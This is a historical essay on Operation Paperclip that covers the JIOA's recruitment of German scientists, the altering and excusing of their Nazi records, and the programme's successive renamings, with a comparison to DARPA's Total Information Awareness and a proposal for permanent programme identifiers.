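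In a declassified letter of 3 August 1951, Benjamin Shute, who directed the High Commission's intelligence office, told Park Armstrong, the State Department's head of intelligence, that the JIOA's recruiters had created a "potentially explosive atmosphere" (CIA, 1951). The High Commission had called together the agencies concerned, had the recruiters sent back to Washington, and headed off official protests from the West German government and the British. Shute blamed the immediate trouble on "free wheeling" by the JIOA, which had split responsibility for the programme between a High Commission official and the Army. He thought the underlying cause was that officials in Washington were treating Germany in 1951 as if it were still 1946. He concluded that "no great confidence" could be placed in the JIOA, and he wanted the State Department to tell the JIOA that it did not control the High Commission's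 staff.

Armstrong met Koepfli and the CIA's head of scientific intelligence on 22 August. The CIA official feared an international incident and passed on a British assessment that the recruiting was clumsy, useful to communist propaganda and likely to have political repercussions if the German government took it up officially. Armstrong preferred to ask the staff of the National Security Council, the president's committee for foreign and defence policy, to study the problem. Koepfli thought the problem might never have arisen if he had managed to fill the post of scientific attaché in Germany. By 5 September the CIA official believed that the Army had ordered recruitment to stop, "for the time being at least".

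The objectors also kept secrets. Allen Dulles, a senior CIA official, advised his colleague to pass on the information in a letter about the British zone but not to show the letter itself to anyone outside the agency.

The pause ended in 1952, when a new team of twenty, including the JIOA's deputy director, set out for Germany. The American high commissioner, John McCloy, told the secretary of state of his "gravest fears" about how West German officials would react. Karl Weber, who ran a CIA operation that questioned people arriving from the east, complained that the recruiters were inept and had already tried to hire some of his people. The JIOA's deputy director and an Army colonel responded by calling the CIA "saboteurs and obstructionists". Recruiting continued, and by Hunt's count Paperclip alone brought in 687 people from 1950 to 1959, compared with 665 before 1950.

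### Why did the objections come from outside the committee?

The services sometimes rejected candidates themselves. In the 1950s an Air Force officer told the JIOA to drop an engineer named Gerhard Klein "for security reasons". But the Air Force also hired Herbert Alfke, a physicist with links to German intelligence, although the FBI and CIA had reported that he might be a security threat. The service that wanted to hire a man could decide for itself whether the benefit outweighed the risk.

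Klaus's seat gave him the right to attend but no control over the files. None of the descriptions of the JIOA mentions a veto for its State Department member, and with three service members and a military staff he would have needed one. The Shute letters do not mention a State Department member of the JIOA. Shute went directly to the department's head of intelligence, as if approaching an outsider. An independent evaluator on the board of a classified AI programme would be in much the same position as Klaus if the developer decided which test results the evaluator could see.

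Unlike Klaus, the State Department's consuls could refuse to admit a recruit, as one did with Kurt Blome. Blome had held a senior post in German biological warfare research, and the Nuremberg court had acquitted him of taking part in human experiments. In 1951 the JIOA's recruiters signed him for the Army Chemical Corps under Project 63. None of the background investigations mentioned his trial. But the American consul in Frankfurt refused to admit him because of a 1945 report by the Alsos investigators, who had heard Blome say repeatedly that he intended to use people in his plague research.

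The consul had a legal duty that did not depend on the JIOA's approval, and had evidence written by people other than the JIOA's recruiters. Project 63 also required visas, so the question of Blome's entry came up while he was still in Germany. The JIOA's officers feared that cancelling his contract would deter other scientists. An Army officer told Blome that the project had ended, and Blome served out his contract as a doctor at Camp King, an American base in Germany.

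The consul's refusal was unusual because it concerned what a man had done under the Nazis. Shute, the CIA and the British objected to how the JIOA recruited, which was causing trouble for their own work, but they did not discuss the recruits' pasts in their 1951 letters. The JIOA's officers could therefore largely set that subject aside. Ellis and seven other officers once discussed Eduard Houdremont, a former Krupp steel manager who was in prison for his part in the company's use of slave labour. He was on their list of people to keep from the Soviet Union, whatever it took. One officer said that the point to consider was "whether the newspaper publicity would be adverse". The JIOA's deputy director answered that if Houdremont was on the list and ought to come, "we should do it regardless of the publicity".

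## How did the security reports on scientists come to be changed?

The officers in Washington who set a recruit's past aside usually knew about it only from a file. The American military government in Germany wrote the file's security report, and the service that employed the man added its own. Wright Field's report on Albert Patin, a factory owner, recorded that he kept the base informed about the "attitude of other scientists". Patin had been a colonel in the SA, the Nazi Party's storm troopers. He admitted in an affidavit that his factory had used slave labour, including 500 Jewish women. Colonel Putt still recommended him for immigration before any other German at the base, according to Hunt's book on Exploring Real History.

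The military government's investigators could check captured membership cards at the Berlin Document Center and take statements from people who had known the scientist. They also had the questionnaire on which every German over eighteen had to declare any Nazi affiliations. The questionnaires were poor evidence. The office that handled them had to distribute more than twelve million with too few staff, and it wrote in a 1947 report that falsification was "flourishing". The jet fuel expert Ernst Eckert denied to Hunt that he had belonged to the SS, until she confronted him with his SS records. He then told her that the Air Force had known, and that its officers "helped us fill out our forms".

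### What counted as an ardent Nazi?

Officials reduced Truman's condition about nominal members and active supporters to a shorter test, whether a man was an "ardent Nazi". The phrase had no agreed meaning, but the denazification courts, German tribunals working under American supervision, supplied a rough one by sorting people into five classes. Class I was for major offenders, including war criminals, and Class V was for people who had resisted the regime or at least stayed passive. By Hunt's account on Exploring Real History, Paperclip's rules barred war criminals and anyone in Class II, the "offenders", but allowed Class IV "followers". A court could therefore make a man eligible by moving him from Class II to Class IV, whatever he had done.

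The JIOA read the reports first and then wrote to the State Department in its own words. In 1950 the Air Force brought over Konrad Schaefer, who had attended the planning meetings for experiments in which doctors at Dachau forced prisoners to drink seawater. A Nuremberg court had tried and acquitted him, and he disclosed the trial on his entry papers. The JIOA's director, Ellis, told the State Department that the agency had found "nothing in his records" to show that Schaefer was a war criminal or an ardent Nazi. The acquittal makes this statement defensible, though it is an odd summary of a man who had been tried at Nuremberg. The Rutherford Institute's *Nazis in America* quotes almost the same words from Arthur Rudolph's file, so they were probably the JIOA's standard wording.

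An adverse security report did little harm while a recruit remained in military custody, because he needed no visa. It became a problem when his employers wanted him to stay. Immigration law barred people who had belonged to Nazi organisations until a new law took effect in December 1952. By 1947 the services were seeking permanent residence for men who had worked for them for a year or two, and they could now lose an engineer in the middle of a project because of an adverse report.

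The court findings should have provided a check on the reports, but most of the recruits had never faced a court. Late in 1947, 350 German specialists were living in the United States, and fewer than five had gone through denazification. Members of the JIOA's governing committee suggested that German courts try the others in their absence. General Lucius Clay, the military governor, refused because German law did not allow such trials even for Nazis still in Germany. He thought it "much better to permit them to remain in the U.S. as Nazis" than to invent a special procedure, and he dropped the idea of trying them. Clay was strict about denazification and had dismissed a scientific adviser who denied that German scientists were Nazis, but he assumed that Paperclip's own background investigations would keep the ardent Nazis out. His decision left the security report as the only real test for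 most recruits.

### What did the JIOA change?

Linda Hunt alleged in "U.S. Coverup of Nazi Scientists", an April 1985 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the JIOA sent unfavourable reports back to Germany and obtained milder ones. Her book, in the part available on Exploring Real History, says more bluntly that in 1948 the agency's officers "simply changed the records" of the scientists they wanted, removing evidence of war crimes and ardent Nazism.

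A revised security report could be honest, since the first investigators worked in a hurry from bad sources and a new witness could justify a new finding. A revision is suspect if all that changed was that the first report had disappointed the employer. The same standard would apply to an office that reran a safety test after a secret AI system had failed it.

The clearest written evidence comes from an official outside the JIOA and concerns court decisions rather than security reports. In 1947 Army intelligence in Germany wanted to exempt 53 former SS officers and intelligence agents from denazification because they had been working for the Americans. Theo Hall, head of the military government branch that enforced the law, feared that an open pardon would attract attention. He proposed letting the cases go through the courts while officials "carefully watched" them. If a court fined or jailed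 anyone, officials could have the decision modified or grant an amnesty. Hall recommended the method because a similar one had been "applied with success" to people wanted for Paperclip. General Robert Walsh, the head of intelligence at the American command in Europe, approved it on 20 November 1947. Hall is a good witness because he was telling a colleague what had worked, not confessing or accusing anyone.

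The JIOA had the record of Emil Salmon, a jet engineer, changed in this way. Salmon signed a Paperclip contract in June 1947, and a month later a court found that he had helped the SS to burn down a synagogue and sentenced him to six months of hard labour. Paperclip officers shipped him to America two days after the verdict. Putt had him sign a statement that his activities in the SA had been only "athletics and sports". Salmon was now a Class II offender, and for three years the JIOA kept his dossier from the State and Justice Departments. In 1950 it told the intelligence staff in Germany to change the court's decision, and Salmon became a Class IV follower. Air Force headquarters acknowledged that it knew of his Nazi activities and wanted him as an immigrant "in spite of this".

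Hunt's evidence is weaker in the case of Rudolf Thauer, who studied the effects of heat on pilots for the Navy. A court first put him in Class II for belonging to the party, the SS, the SA and five other Nazi organisations. It moved him to Class IV after receiving 21 statements in his favour from well-known people. Hunt treats this as part of the same pattern, but Thauer's friends could have supplied the statements without any help from American officers. He then stopped mentioning the SS on his Paperclip forms, which is more telling.

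Sometimes the JIOA left the evidence unchanged and excused it. Kurt Debus, later the first director of the Kennedy Space Center, had reported a colleague to the Gestapo for making anti-Hitler statements. James Skinner, the JIOA's deputy director, signed a security certificate that described this as an example of ardent Nazism but concluded that Debus's value to the Army outweighed it. Exploring Real History reproduces a passage in which Skinner also wrote that a "conscientious and patriotic, though short-sighted person" could have acted as Debus did. The reasoning is dreadful, and nothing in Truman's condition clearly gave Skinner the power to weigh usefulness against Nazism. But the certificate stated the offence, so an official who read it could disagree. Debus had to wait for his immigration papers until the new law came into force in 1952. Salmon's handlers had good reason to expect that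 candour would cause delay.

### Wev's case for dropping the subject

Captain Wev, the JIOA's director during the disputed revisions, put his opinion of the rule in writing. A staff memorandum of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments quotes two of his papers from the spring of 1948. In the March letter to the State Department, he wrote that "responsible officials" believed Nazism no longer mattered much to national security, now that communism threatened the whole world. He called "beating a dead Nazi horse" an apt phrase for caring about the recruits' affiliations, so the phrase was probably already in use.

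On 27 April he wrote to the Pentagon's director of intelligence, criticising the Justice Department and other agencies for investigating too scrupulously and for "biased considerations" about the recruits' political past. He warned that if delay and opposition continued, the scientists could end up in Russian hands.

By then, as Physics Today describes, denying German specialists to the Soviet Union was overtaking the use of their skills as the programme's main purpose. Previously, if a man had a bad security report, the Army could leave him in Germany and lose only his work. With the new aim, sending him home might hand him to the Soviets, and the worse his record was in Germany, the fewer reasons he had to stay in the western zones.

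The two papers are evidence of motive, but neither contains an order to alter a report. In one respect they also count against the idea of a secret plot. Wev told the State Department, whose agreement he needed, that he thought the recruits' Nazi past should hardly matter. Someone quietly deceiving that department would have been wiser to praise the rule, though Wev may have tried both persuasion and deception.

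### Strughold's certificate

The JIOA does not seem to have needed a new report to clear Hubertus Strughold. The April 1947 report that inferred his sympathy with Nazism from his successful career remained on file, and the Advisory Committee's staff noted that investigators had questioned whether he met the standard for denazification. Wev still granted the certificate in September 1948.

The report was also less damaging than it could have been. In September 1946 a Nuremberg investigator questioned Hermann Becker-Freyseng, a doctor who worked some afternoons at Strughold's wartime institute. Becker-Freyseng told him that Strughold had known about the experiments on prisoners at Dachau and had received copies of the reports on them. According to Hunt, nearly eighty men died in a low-pressure chamber in one series of these experiments. Asked whether Strughold could have stopped work by his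 institute's doctors, Becker-Freyseng answered that the director "could do what he wanted there". Becker-Freyseng, whom a court later sentenced to twenty years, was under arrest and had every reason to spread the blame. Even so, his answers were much better grounds for an inquiry than Strughold's success under Hitler. Hunt found that no American official arrested or interrogated Strughold or called him as a witness.

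In 1952 Strughold wrote "Not in my opinion" on a civil service form, in answer to a question about whether he had ever belonged to a fascist organisation. This also caused little concern.

### Von Braun's two reports

American officers looked into the politics of von Braun's team before any of its members left Germany. In June 1945 Second Lieutenant Walter Jessel, a German Jew who had emigrated in 1933, had orders to separate the technicians from the "Nazi hangers-on". The historian Brian Crim compares Jessel's diary with his official screening report in Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun’s “Rocket Team” and America’s Military-Industrial Complex*. Jessel called the men "all unrepentant Nazis aware of their bargaining power" in his diary, but judged in the report that few of them were fanatics. He added that they felt no share in Germany's guilt and would sell their weapon to whoever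 paid. His superiors passed his doubts up the chain of command, but these did not sway the officers who wanted the team.

The military government then assessed von Braun twice. Writers usually summarise the first report, from 1947, as finding him a security threat, and some add that it classed him as an ardent Nazi. The Rutherford Institute quotes the sentence "No derogatory information is available on the subject" from the revised report of 1948, followed by a statement that he was not a threat to the United States. The Institute also dates his arrival to 1948, nearly three years too late, so it is a shaky source for exact wording. The quoted sentence cannot be true of a former SS officer, and the original may well have gone on to mention his memberships. The quotation therefore doesn't settle whether the report left out his SS rank or listed it and played it down.

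The change of conclusion is better established than the wording, but its cause is harder to say. Von Braun had by then worked for the Army for more than two years, and a background investigation in 1948 was generally favourable, so officials could point to his conduct in America to show that he was not a risk. That would not answer Truman's question, which was about what he had been in Germany. His JIOA dossier might have shown who asked for the second report and why, but it never reached the archives.

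### The man they sent back

Georg Rickhey's case seems to show the opposite. He had been general manager of the Mittelwerk, the underground factory where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp built V-2s, and he boasted of the post on papers he filed with Wright Field and the JIOA. He started work at Wright Field in July 1946, while he was on the Army's own lists of men wanted for murder.

The screening process did not catch Rickhey. In October 1946 Hermann Nehlson, an older engineer who had never joined the party, lost his temper over Rickhey's late-night card games and wrote to an employer in New York that Rickhey had been the "chief culprit" in the hanging of twelve prisoners. Military censors read the letter, and in December an officer at Air Forces headquarters asked Army intelligence to investigate. The Air Forces did not assign an investigator, Major Eugene Smith, until 2 May 1947,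 the same day headquarters signed Rickhey to a new five-year contract. Smith had him arrested, and guards took him back to Germany on 19 May.

At the trial, which began in August at the former Dachau camp, the judges convicted fifteen defendants and acquitted four, including Rickhey. They had an incomplete record. The defence asked for von Braun to testify in person, but the Army's rocket officers refused on security grounds, though he had made a private trip to Germany that February. The defence also asked for the factory's papers. Wright Field had received 42 boxes of them and put Rickhey in charge of translating them, and all except a handful had disappeared. A former secretary at the factory testified that reports accusing prisoners of sabotage, which often led to hangings, would have come from Rudolph, not Rickhey.

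The verdict may have been correct. Rickhey's return shows that the Army did not protect every recruit, and Hunt thinks he was easier to give up than von Braun because he was a manager with no rare skill. When a State Department official later telephoned to ask whether any specialist had gone back for trial, Montie Cone of Army intelligence admitted that one had. He explained in a note that the case was already public and he "did not dare deny the story".

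### Was there a conspiracy?

Hunt thinks there was a conspiracy, and blames "a small group of men in the Pentagon" (in the pages scanned by Exploring Real History). The British journalist Tom Bower called his 1987 book *The Paperclip Conspiracy*. Kasten's review of it, *In The Name Of Scientific Gain, We Whitewashed Nazi Scientists*, describes Bower's case that dossiers were forged and evidence was suppressed. Annie Jacobsen, who published another book on Paperclip in 2014, described wider involvement in an interview with WRVO (2014), saying that people at several levels rewrote the reports, from bureaucrats in Army intelligence up to generals.

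The cases Hunt reports fit Jacobsen's description better than Hunt's own. Hall worked for the military government, Walsh for the European command and Putt for the Air Force, and the JIOA needed people like them because it could not change a German court's decision from Washington. They wrote to one another about these methods as routine office business. They hid things from the State and Justice Departments, which is serious, but more than a small group was involved, and none of them seems to have thought the arrangement needed much hiding from colleagues.

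Michael Neufeld, von Braun's biographer, accepts that officers covered up or whitewashed the records of men with links to experiments on prisoners. But his Space Review article on Jacobsen's book *Operation Paperclip* objects that she, Hunt and Bower concentrate on scandals, when many of the specialists never belonged to the Nazi Party, the SA or the SS. He also complains that these writers do not give proper archival references. That is unfair to Hunt, whose notes generally name the record group and the person's dossier. His point about proportion is stronger. The cases of Salmon, Debus and Strughold prove that the JIOA got round the rule, but they were three of more than 1,500 specialists, and the worst cases attract the most research. To estimate reliably how often this happened, someone would have to compare the successive reports in a random sample of dossiers.

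The JIOA did not purge its files thoroughly. Theodor Zobel, an aerodynamics specialist at Wright Field, was accused of experimenting on people in a wind tunnel in occupied France. Hunt found the 1946 security report of these accusations in Zobel's JIOA dossier, where it had been for about forty years. Patin's affidavit about his slave workers was also in the agency's files. Because the JIOA decided which papers to send to other departments, it could mislead them without destroying any.

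Congress's auditors doubted there was a conspiracy, but they were investigating a broader question. According to the Museum of Tolerance's *American Anti-Nazism*, their 1978 report found that the available evidence did not support claims of a widespread plot to obstruct investigations of alleged Nazi criminals. The auditors added that agencies had limited their access to records. GAO (1985), published two months after Hunt's article, found no agency programme to help Nazis immigrate, but the auditors again could not be sure they had seen everything. This inquiry dealt mainly with intelligence work in Europe, so it provides little evidence on whether the JIOA altered reports.

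The best argument against a conspiracy is that the policy itself had changed. The title of one of two 1990 articles on the subject by John Gimbel, a historian of the occupation, puts "Paperclip Conspiracy" in quotation marks and links it with American denazification policy (both articles are listed in Cal Poly Humboldt's *Gimbel, John*). A good deal of evidence supports this argument. Clay excused the recruits from trial in 1947, and the State Department gave up its security decisions at about the same time. Denazification broke down in 1948, and Clay, under pressure from conservative congressmen who controlled his budget, announced that the war crimes trials would end that year. An officer who softened a report in 1948 could reasonably feel that he was following the government's real wishes.

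Crim's position is compatible with this but doesn't excuse the officers. He told Djangi that the vetting was "deliberately shoddy". A review quoted on a bookseller's page for his book *Our Germans* (Crim, 2018) highlights his argument that Paperclip widened a rift between the State Department and a rising national security bureaucracy. On that reading, the government had no single policy by 1948, because the security agencies had adopted a new one while the immigration law and Truman's condition still reflected the old one.

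The officers' conduct suggests they knew the old rule still applied. If it had lapsed by 1948, the JIOA would have had no need to withhold Salmon's dossier from the State and Justice Departments until 1950, or to have a German court's finding changed before sharing the dossier.

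## What did the changes of name do?

The JIOA had Emil Salmon's court finding changed in 1950, more than two years after Paperclip had officially ended. Scientists kept arriving under the Paperclip name throughout the 1950s, and others came through programmes with different names run by the same office. As a result, historians and official bodies disagree by hundreds on how many people came, and by about twenty-five years on when the programme ended.

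The JIOA used at least five names. Most of the detail on the last three comes from Linda Hunt's book, in the copy on Exploring Real History.

| Name | In use | Aim | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast | July 1945 to March 1946 | Shorten the war against Japan | Joint Chiefs' order; military custody without visas, then return to Germany |
| Paperclip | From March 1946 | Use German skills and, from September 1946, deny them to rivals | Overcast's terms at first, then the policy Truman approved; custody first, visas later |
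| National Interest | From 1948 | Supply universities and defence companies | Admission of individuals for civilian work on grounds of national interest |
| Project 63 | From November 1950 | Get scientists out of Soviet reach | Six-month visas and a payment of $5,000 |
| Defense Scientists Immigration Program | From about the end of 1956 | Continue Paperclip without openly soliciting | Paperclip's rules, with a ban on active recruiting |

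The National Interest and Project 63 programmes ran alongside Paperclip. Officials replaced one name with another only twice, in 1946 and 1956, for very different reasons.

### Why did Overcast become Paperclip?

In a memo of 13 March 1946, the secretary of the Joint Chiefs replaced the code word Overcast with Paperclip "due to the compromise of the latter word". He added that the old word's meaning was still secure and would now apply to the new one. James McGovern printed the memo in his 1965 book *Crossbow and Overcast*, and a web forum discussion, *Operation Paperclip etymology*, reproduces it. According to McGovern, Germans living near the camp that housed the scientists' families had started calling it Camp Overcast.

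Air & Space Forces Magazine says instead that protests over the use of former enemies forced the change. This is less convincing, since the protesters objected to the scientists, and a new code word would not have met that objection. Accounts that put the change in November 1945 usually trace the name to officers who put paperclips on the files of the men they wanted. The officers may have inspired the word, but the memo is better evidence for the date.

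The change from Overcast to Paperclip was an ordinary administrative one. The memo gives the old name, the new name and the date, and shows that both names refer to the same programme, so anyone who held it could follow the files from one to the other. The new name didn't change the rules either. Paperclip ran on Overcast's temporary terms for almost six months, until Truman approved the larger programme.

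### How did Paperclip end and carry on?

Paperclip's official end date is 30 September 1947. GAO's *Nazis And Axis Collaborators Were Used To Further U.S. Anti-Communist Objectives* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, used that date, and the Army historian Stewart still used it in 2024. According to the GAO report, the government could afterwards consider foreigners only in special cases and in the interest of national security. But these special cases seem to have outnumbered the regular ones, since by Hunt's figures more people came under Paperclip in the 1950s than in all the years before 1950.

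The JIOA acted as though the programme was still running. The roster that Ellis sent the CIA in July 1951 was one issue of a regular list that still carried Paperclip's name. A week later, in his letter of complaint from Germany in the CIA files, Shute called the recruiters' scheme Project 63 and added "ex-Paperclip" in brackets, as if Project 63 had replaced Paperclip. Shute had a security clearance and had spent weeks dealing with the JIOA's activities, so he was better placed than almost any outsider to get the names right.

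His confusion is understandable, because the projects shared staff, lists and purposes. Although Project 63's only admitted purpose was denial, the JIOA's director in 1954, Crabbe (1954), told the CIA that a specialist could go on its list for either of two reasons: he could contribute a great deal to American defence, or an enemy's use of him would be a serious threat. These were Paperclip's two aims. Six of the twenty people who went to Germany to recruit for Project 63 in 1952 were themselves Paperclip specialists, according to CIA's *Project 63* (1952). (That memorandum also gives the visit a friendlier ending than Hunt does. The officers who had thought of the local officials as "saboteurs" told them after the meeting that they had been helpful.)

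It was reasonable to give Project 63 its own name. Its recruits came on visas to look for work, whereas Paperclip's early recruits came in custody to jobs the military had already chosen. National Interest also differed from Paperclip, because its recruits worked for civilian employers. One of them, Guido Wuensch, the technical director of a German instrument company, spent six months with a firm in Indiana and then went back to his old post. Using separate names for programmes with different terms is good record-keeping, provided that someone also keeps a list of everything the office runs.

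### The name that the Germans objected to

In 1956 the West German government asked the American ambassador, James Conant, to have Paperclip shut down. It had complained for years about recruiting by American companies, and the secretary of state had already written to the companies telling them to stop. Conant agreed and urged Washington to end the programme before the Germans made a formal protest.

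That November Lieutenant General Robert Schow, the head of Army intelligence, told the JIOA that its projects would continue. He recommended that it concentrate on current cases and immediately stop active recruiting in Germany. The Joint Chiefs thought this would satisfy the Germans. The JIOA's director, Air Force Colonel Stone Christopher, then renamed Paperclip the Defense Scientists Immigration Program. He later told Hunt, "I changed the name because the Germans objected to 'Paperclip'".

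Officials told the State Department that the military would accept applications from interested scientists but no longer had a formal project to solicit them. Both claims were defensible. The recruiters did stop approaching people openly, but this did little to hinder recruitment. George Meidlein, an Army sergeant who had worked on the contracts for years, recalled that scientists already in America told colleagues at home whom to contact. Hunt writes that anyone who walked into the recruiters' office in Germany after the change would find a contract waiting. Ninety-four Germans and Austrians arrived in 1957 alone, and the JIOA's staff kept calling the programme Paperclip.

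The restraint came under pressure within a year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. On 1 November the Army's head of intelligence collection in Europe, a former JIOA director, asked Schow for permission to recruit a large number of Germans and have them ready in the New York hotel the programme used. He also suggested spending less time on background investigations.

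After September 1947, an official could truthfully have said that general recruitment under Paperclip had ended, because later arrivals counted as special cases. From 1957, he could have added that no programme of that name existed. The clearest example of such a true but misleading statement is the one made to the State Department in 1956. Its wording was accurate enough, but by Christopher's own account the new name was meant to placate the Germans, and it let them think the programme they had complained about was gone. The evidence is one man's recollection decades later, though he had little reason to invent it.

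The 1946 change of name preserved the continuity of the record, but the 1956 change broke it. The 1956 change was made to stop diplomats and the West German government from connecting the old name with the new, though they were the people who needed to be able to do so.

Hunt goes further, calling the 1947 end date "sheer propaganda" and counting GAO among those who repeated it. That seems unfair to the auditors, who gave a count of recruits up to April 1951 two sentences later. Their treatment of Paperclip did mislead in another way. In the report's summary, they told Congress that they had found no programme to help Nazis immigrate, but left out the exception for Paperclip that begins the same statement in the body of the report.

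### What does each total include?

The National Archives figure of more than 1,500 is a count of dossiers on specialists who came under Paperclip "and similar programs", in a series dated 1945 to 1958. It therefore appears to include people from Project 63 and National Interest, but it leaves out anyone who came after 1958. It also omits von Braun, whose file is missing.

Hunt's figure of at least 1,600 covers only specialists who came under Paperclip itself, up to 1973. She adds thousands of dependants and "hundreds" of people from the two related projects. She counts 665 people up to 1950 and 687 from 1950 to 1959, a total of 1,352, so about 250 more must have come between 1960 and 1973 to reach 1,600. The totals of 1,500 and 1,600 cover different projects and different years, so they are not two estimates of the same number. If Hunt is right, the total across all the names the JIOA used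 is at least 1,800.

The staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments listed Hunt's book among their sources, so their ambiguous total of "1,600 scientists and their dependents" is probably a shortened version of her figure. If so, the dependants are in addition to the 1,600.

GAO counted 528 scientists and engineers by April 1951, but Hunt gives 665 for an earlier date, so later arrivals cannot explain the gap. Hunt notes that Paperclip also brought in translators, military officers and a patent lawyer. The auditors may have left such people out, but this is a guess.

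The end dates have similar explanations:

- **1947** is when general recruitment formally stopped.
- **1959** is the last year in Hunt's count by decade, and some reference works give it as the end.
- **1962** is when the JIOA closed, although the papers of the renamed programme run to 1970.
- **1973** is Hunt's date for the end of the whole operation, and the Advisory Committee's staff also put it in the early 1970s.

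The choice of total affects how serious the abuses look. Salmon, Debus and Strughold all joined the programme in the 1940s. By the late 1950s, according to Hunt, most recruits were younger men who had been soldiers during the war and had little experience as scientists. Altered or excused records among the 1940s recruits look less than half as common when measured against 1,500 people as they do against GAO's 528. The smaller group is therefore the better one for estimating how often the JIOA got round Truman's condition.

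### Total Information Awareness

A data-mining programme had a similar change of name half a century later. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Total Information Awareness, which was meant to detect terrorist plans by searching huge collections of records, such as travel and financial data. Critics saw it as mass surveillance. In May 2003 the agency renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but kept the initials and the research the same. It told Congress that the old name had given some people the impression that the system would build files on American citizens.

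Congress cut off the money that September, in the defence appropriations act for 2004. It seems to have expected another change of name, because section 8131 covers the programme under both names, "any successor program" and the individual components. But the section exempts certain counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. Agencies could use these only in operations overseas or against people who were not American citizens.

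In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two of the main components had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Information Awareness Prototype System had been renamed Basketball, and Genoa II had been renamed Topsail. That month Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close the programme, asked intelligence officials whether its projects were continuing elsewhere. The director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they did not know. The deputy director of national intelligence offered to answer in a closed session.

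Harris's reporting does not prove that anyone broke the law, because the exception may have covered both projects. But the annex was secret, so the public had no way to check. Even a senator on the intelligence committee, who was cleared to read it, had to ask whether the work still existed.

### What would a permanent identifier have shown?

One remedy is to give each programme a number that stays the same when its name, sponsor or code word changes. An office outside the programme would issue the number when the first money is spent. If part of the work splits off, the new project would get its own number, and a register would record which programme it came from.

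A register of this kind would have shown Shute in 1951 that Paperclip and Project 63 were both open and that one office, the JIOA, ran them. In 1956 the State Department would have seen a new title against an old number. The register would also have recorded a change of sponsor. In February 1954 a JIOA officer told the CIA that officials were thinking of moving the agency from the Joint Chiefs to the assistant secretary of defence for research, according to CIA's *Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency* (1954). The apparent reason was a harmless wish to work more closely with scientists. But when the work passed to the Secretary of Defense's office in 1962, anyone searching only the Joint Chiefs' files would have lost track of it.

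The GAO auditors of 1985 would have gained the most from a complete list of numbers, which would have helped them more than a stronger right of access. The agencies gave them everything they asked for, including thousands of documents, many of them classified. But GAO explained that intelligence agencies often give projects innocuous names, so it could not be sure that it had requested all the relevant files.

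In the later case, the register would have listed Basketball and Topsail as offshoots of Total Information Awareness, so Wyden could have looked up the answer to his question. The argument would then have been about whether the exception covered the two projects, which a committee can settle.

There is good reason to classify the register, since a public one could help foreign intelligence services to map secret work. A classified register would still be useful, because Shute, Wyden and the auditors could all read secret papers. A harder problem is deciding when a project counts as new. Project 63 had its own terms and deserved its own number, but someone would still have had to record its link to Paperclip, and the JIOA had reasons to leave that out. The office that keeps the register would have to make the decision. Even then, the numbers would show only that a programme existed and what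 it grew out of, and would not have revealed what the JIOA was keeping out of Salmon's file.

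## What were Congress, the press and the public told at the time?

It was public knowledge that German scientists worked for the American military, even while the JIOA was keeping Salmon's file from two departments. The War Department had announced it in October 1945, and pollsters asked the public about it a year later. But officials withheld the recruits' names and political records, and said almost nothing about how they judged those records.

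### The announcement of October 1945

On 1 October the War Department announced that a group of outstanding German scientists was coming to the United States, voluntarily and under Army supervision, to make use of developments "deemed vital to our national security", according to the Timaru Herald's *German Scientists* (1945), a New Zealand report of the announcement. The department did not name the scientists. Linda Hunt, in the book on Exploring Real History, quotes a similar statement about "carefully selected scientists and technologists" and dates the press release to 9 October. A spokesman told reporters to expect "no interviews, no itineraries, no pictures".

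The Joint Chiefs had approved Overcast to shorten a war that was now over. The public heard a justification with no end date, national security, eleven months before Truman approved a policy based on it.

Judging by Hunt's evidence on the other claims, the scientists do seem to have come to America willingly, but supervision was patchy. Nobody met the rocket engineer Ernst Steinhoff at the boat, and he hitchhiked to his job at a weapons testing ground in Maryland. The group also included people who were neither scientists nor technologists, such as Armin Stelzner, a former army major who worked as a translator.

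The scientists may have been "carefully selected" for their technical skills, but not for their politics. Most of the officers who interviewed new arrivals at the fort in Boston Harbor did not ask whether they were ardent Nazis or wanted for war crimes. One officer wrote on Arthur Rudolph's form "100% NAZI, dangerous type, security threat" and suggested interning him. The remark went into Rudolph's file, but later investigators generally ignored it, though they occasionally discussed it. The War Department's public account was very different from what a reporter would have learned from that form.

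In December 1945 a troopship brought 25 German scientists to New York, where port officials refused to let journalists question them (The Evening Star's *25 German scientists arrive in New York* (1945)). A week later the Otago Daily Times's *German Scientists* (1945) reported that civilian agencies, including the Department of the Interior, were also using the scientists. Officials spoke freely about the results, which included new processes for making synthetic rubber and high-octane petrol.

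### Patterson's figure, and what a reporter added

In February 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson revealed that 130 German specialists had come to work on military projects and that about 140 more would follow. In *U.S., British battle Russians in sinister ‘game’ for scientists*, a report from Berlin for the Pittsburgh Press, Morgan (1946) gave details that Patterson had left out. Morgan reported that many of the men were Nazis and that the Army had attracted them with extra food for their families and pay that, by one account, matched their salaries under Hitler plus six dollars a day. Morgan also printed the code name Overcast and explained what it stood for.

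Three weeks later the Joint Chiefs dropped the code name as compromised. The newspaper report may have contributed as much as the gossip around the families' camp. The Joint Chiefs' secretary still thought the word's meaning was secure, although a Pittsburgh newspaper had already printed it.

Morgan's report also weakens Hunt's claim that the removal of scientists from the Soviet zone was a well-kept secret. Hunt writes that American officers had taken staff of the Zeiss optical works in Jena by force, and that the Joint Chiefs feared public embarrassment if this came out. Morgan had already reported that the Americans took nearly all the scientists from the lens factory there. He added that most of the 1,500 scientists who were moved out of the future Soviet zone went voluntarily, but understood that refusing would have made no difference.

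Not all of the programme's critics wanted stricter vetting. Morgan quoted Roger Adams, an American chemist who was advising the military government and had spoken to reporters in Berlin. Adams thought it "unfair and illogical" to pay a premium for weapons scientists while hundreds of others were out of work or in detention camps. He also complained that the Army's automatic arrests had caught many experts who were not Nazis. Readers of the article could have concluded that the Army was treating scientists too harshly as well as being too lenient with Nazis.

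Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, objected for another reason. In January 1946 he told Truman privately that replacing qualified Americans with imported Germans seemed "decidedly unwise". Truman replied that he had been "morally certain that our home boys would not want any competition". Neither man mentioned Nazism in the lines Hunt quotes.

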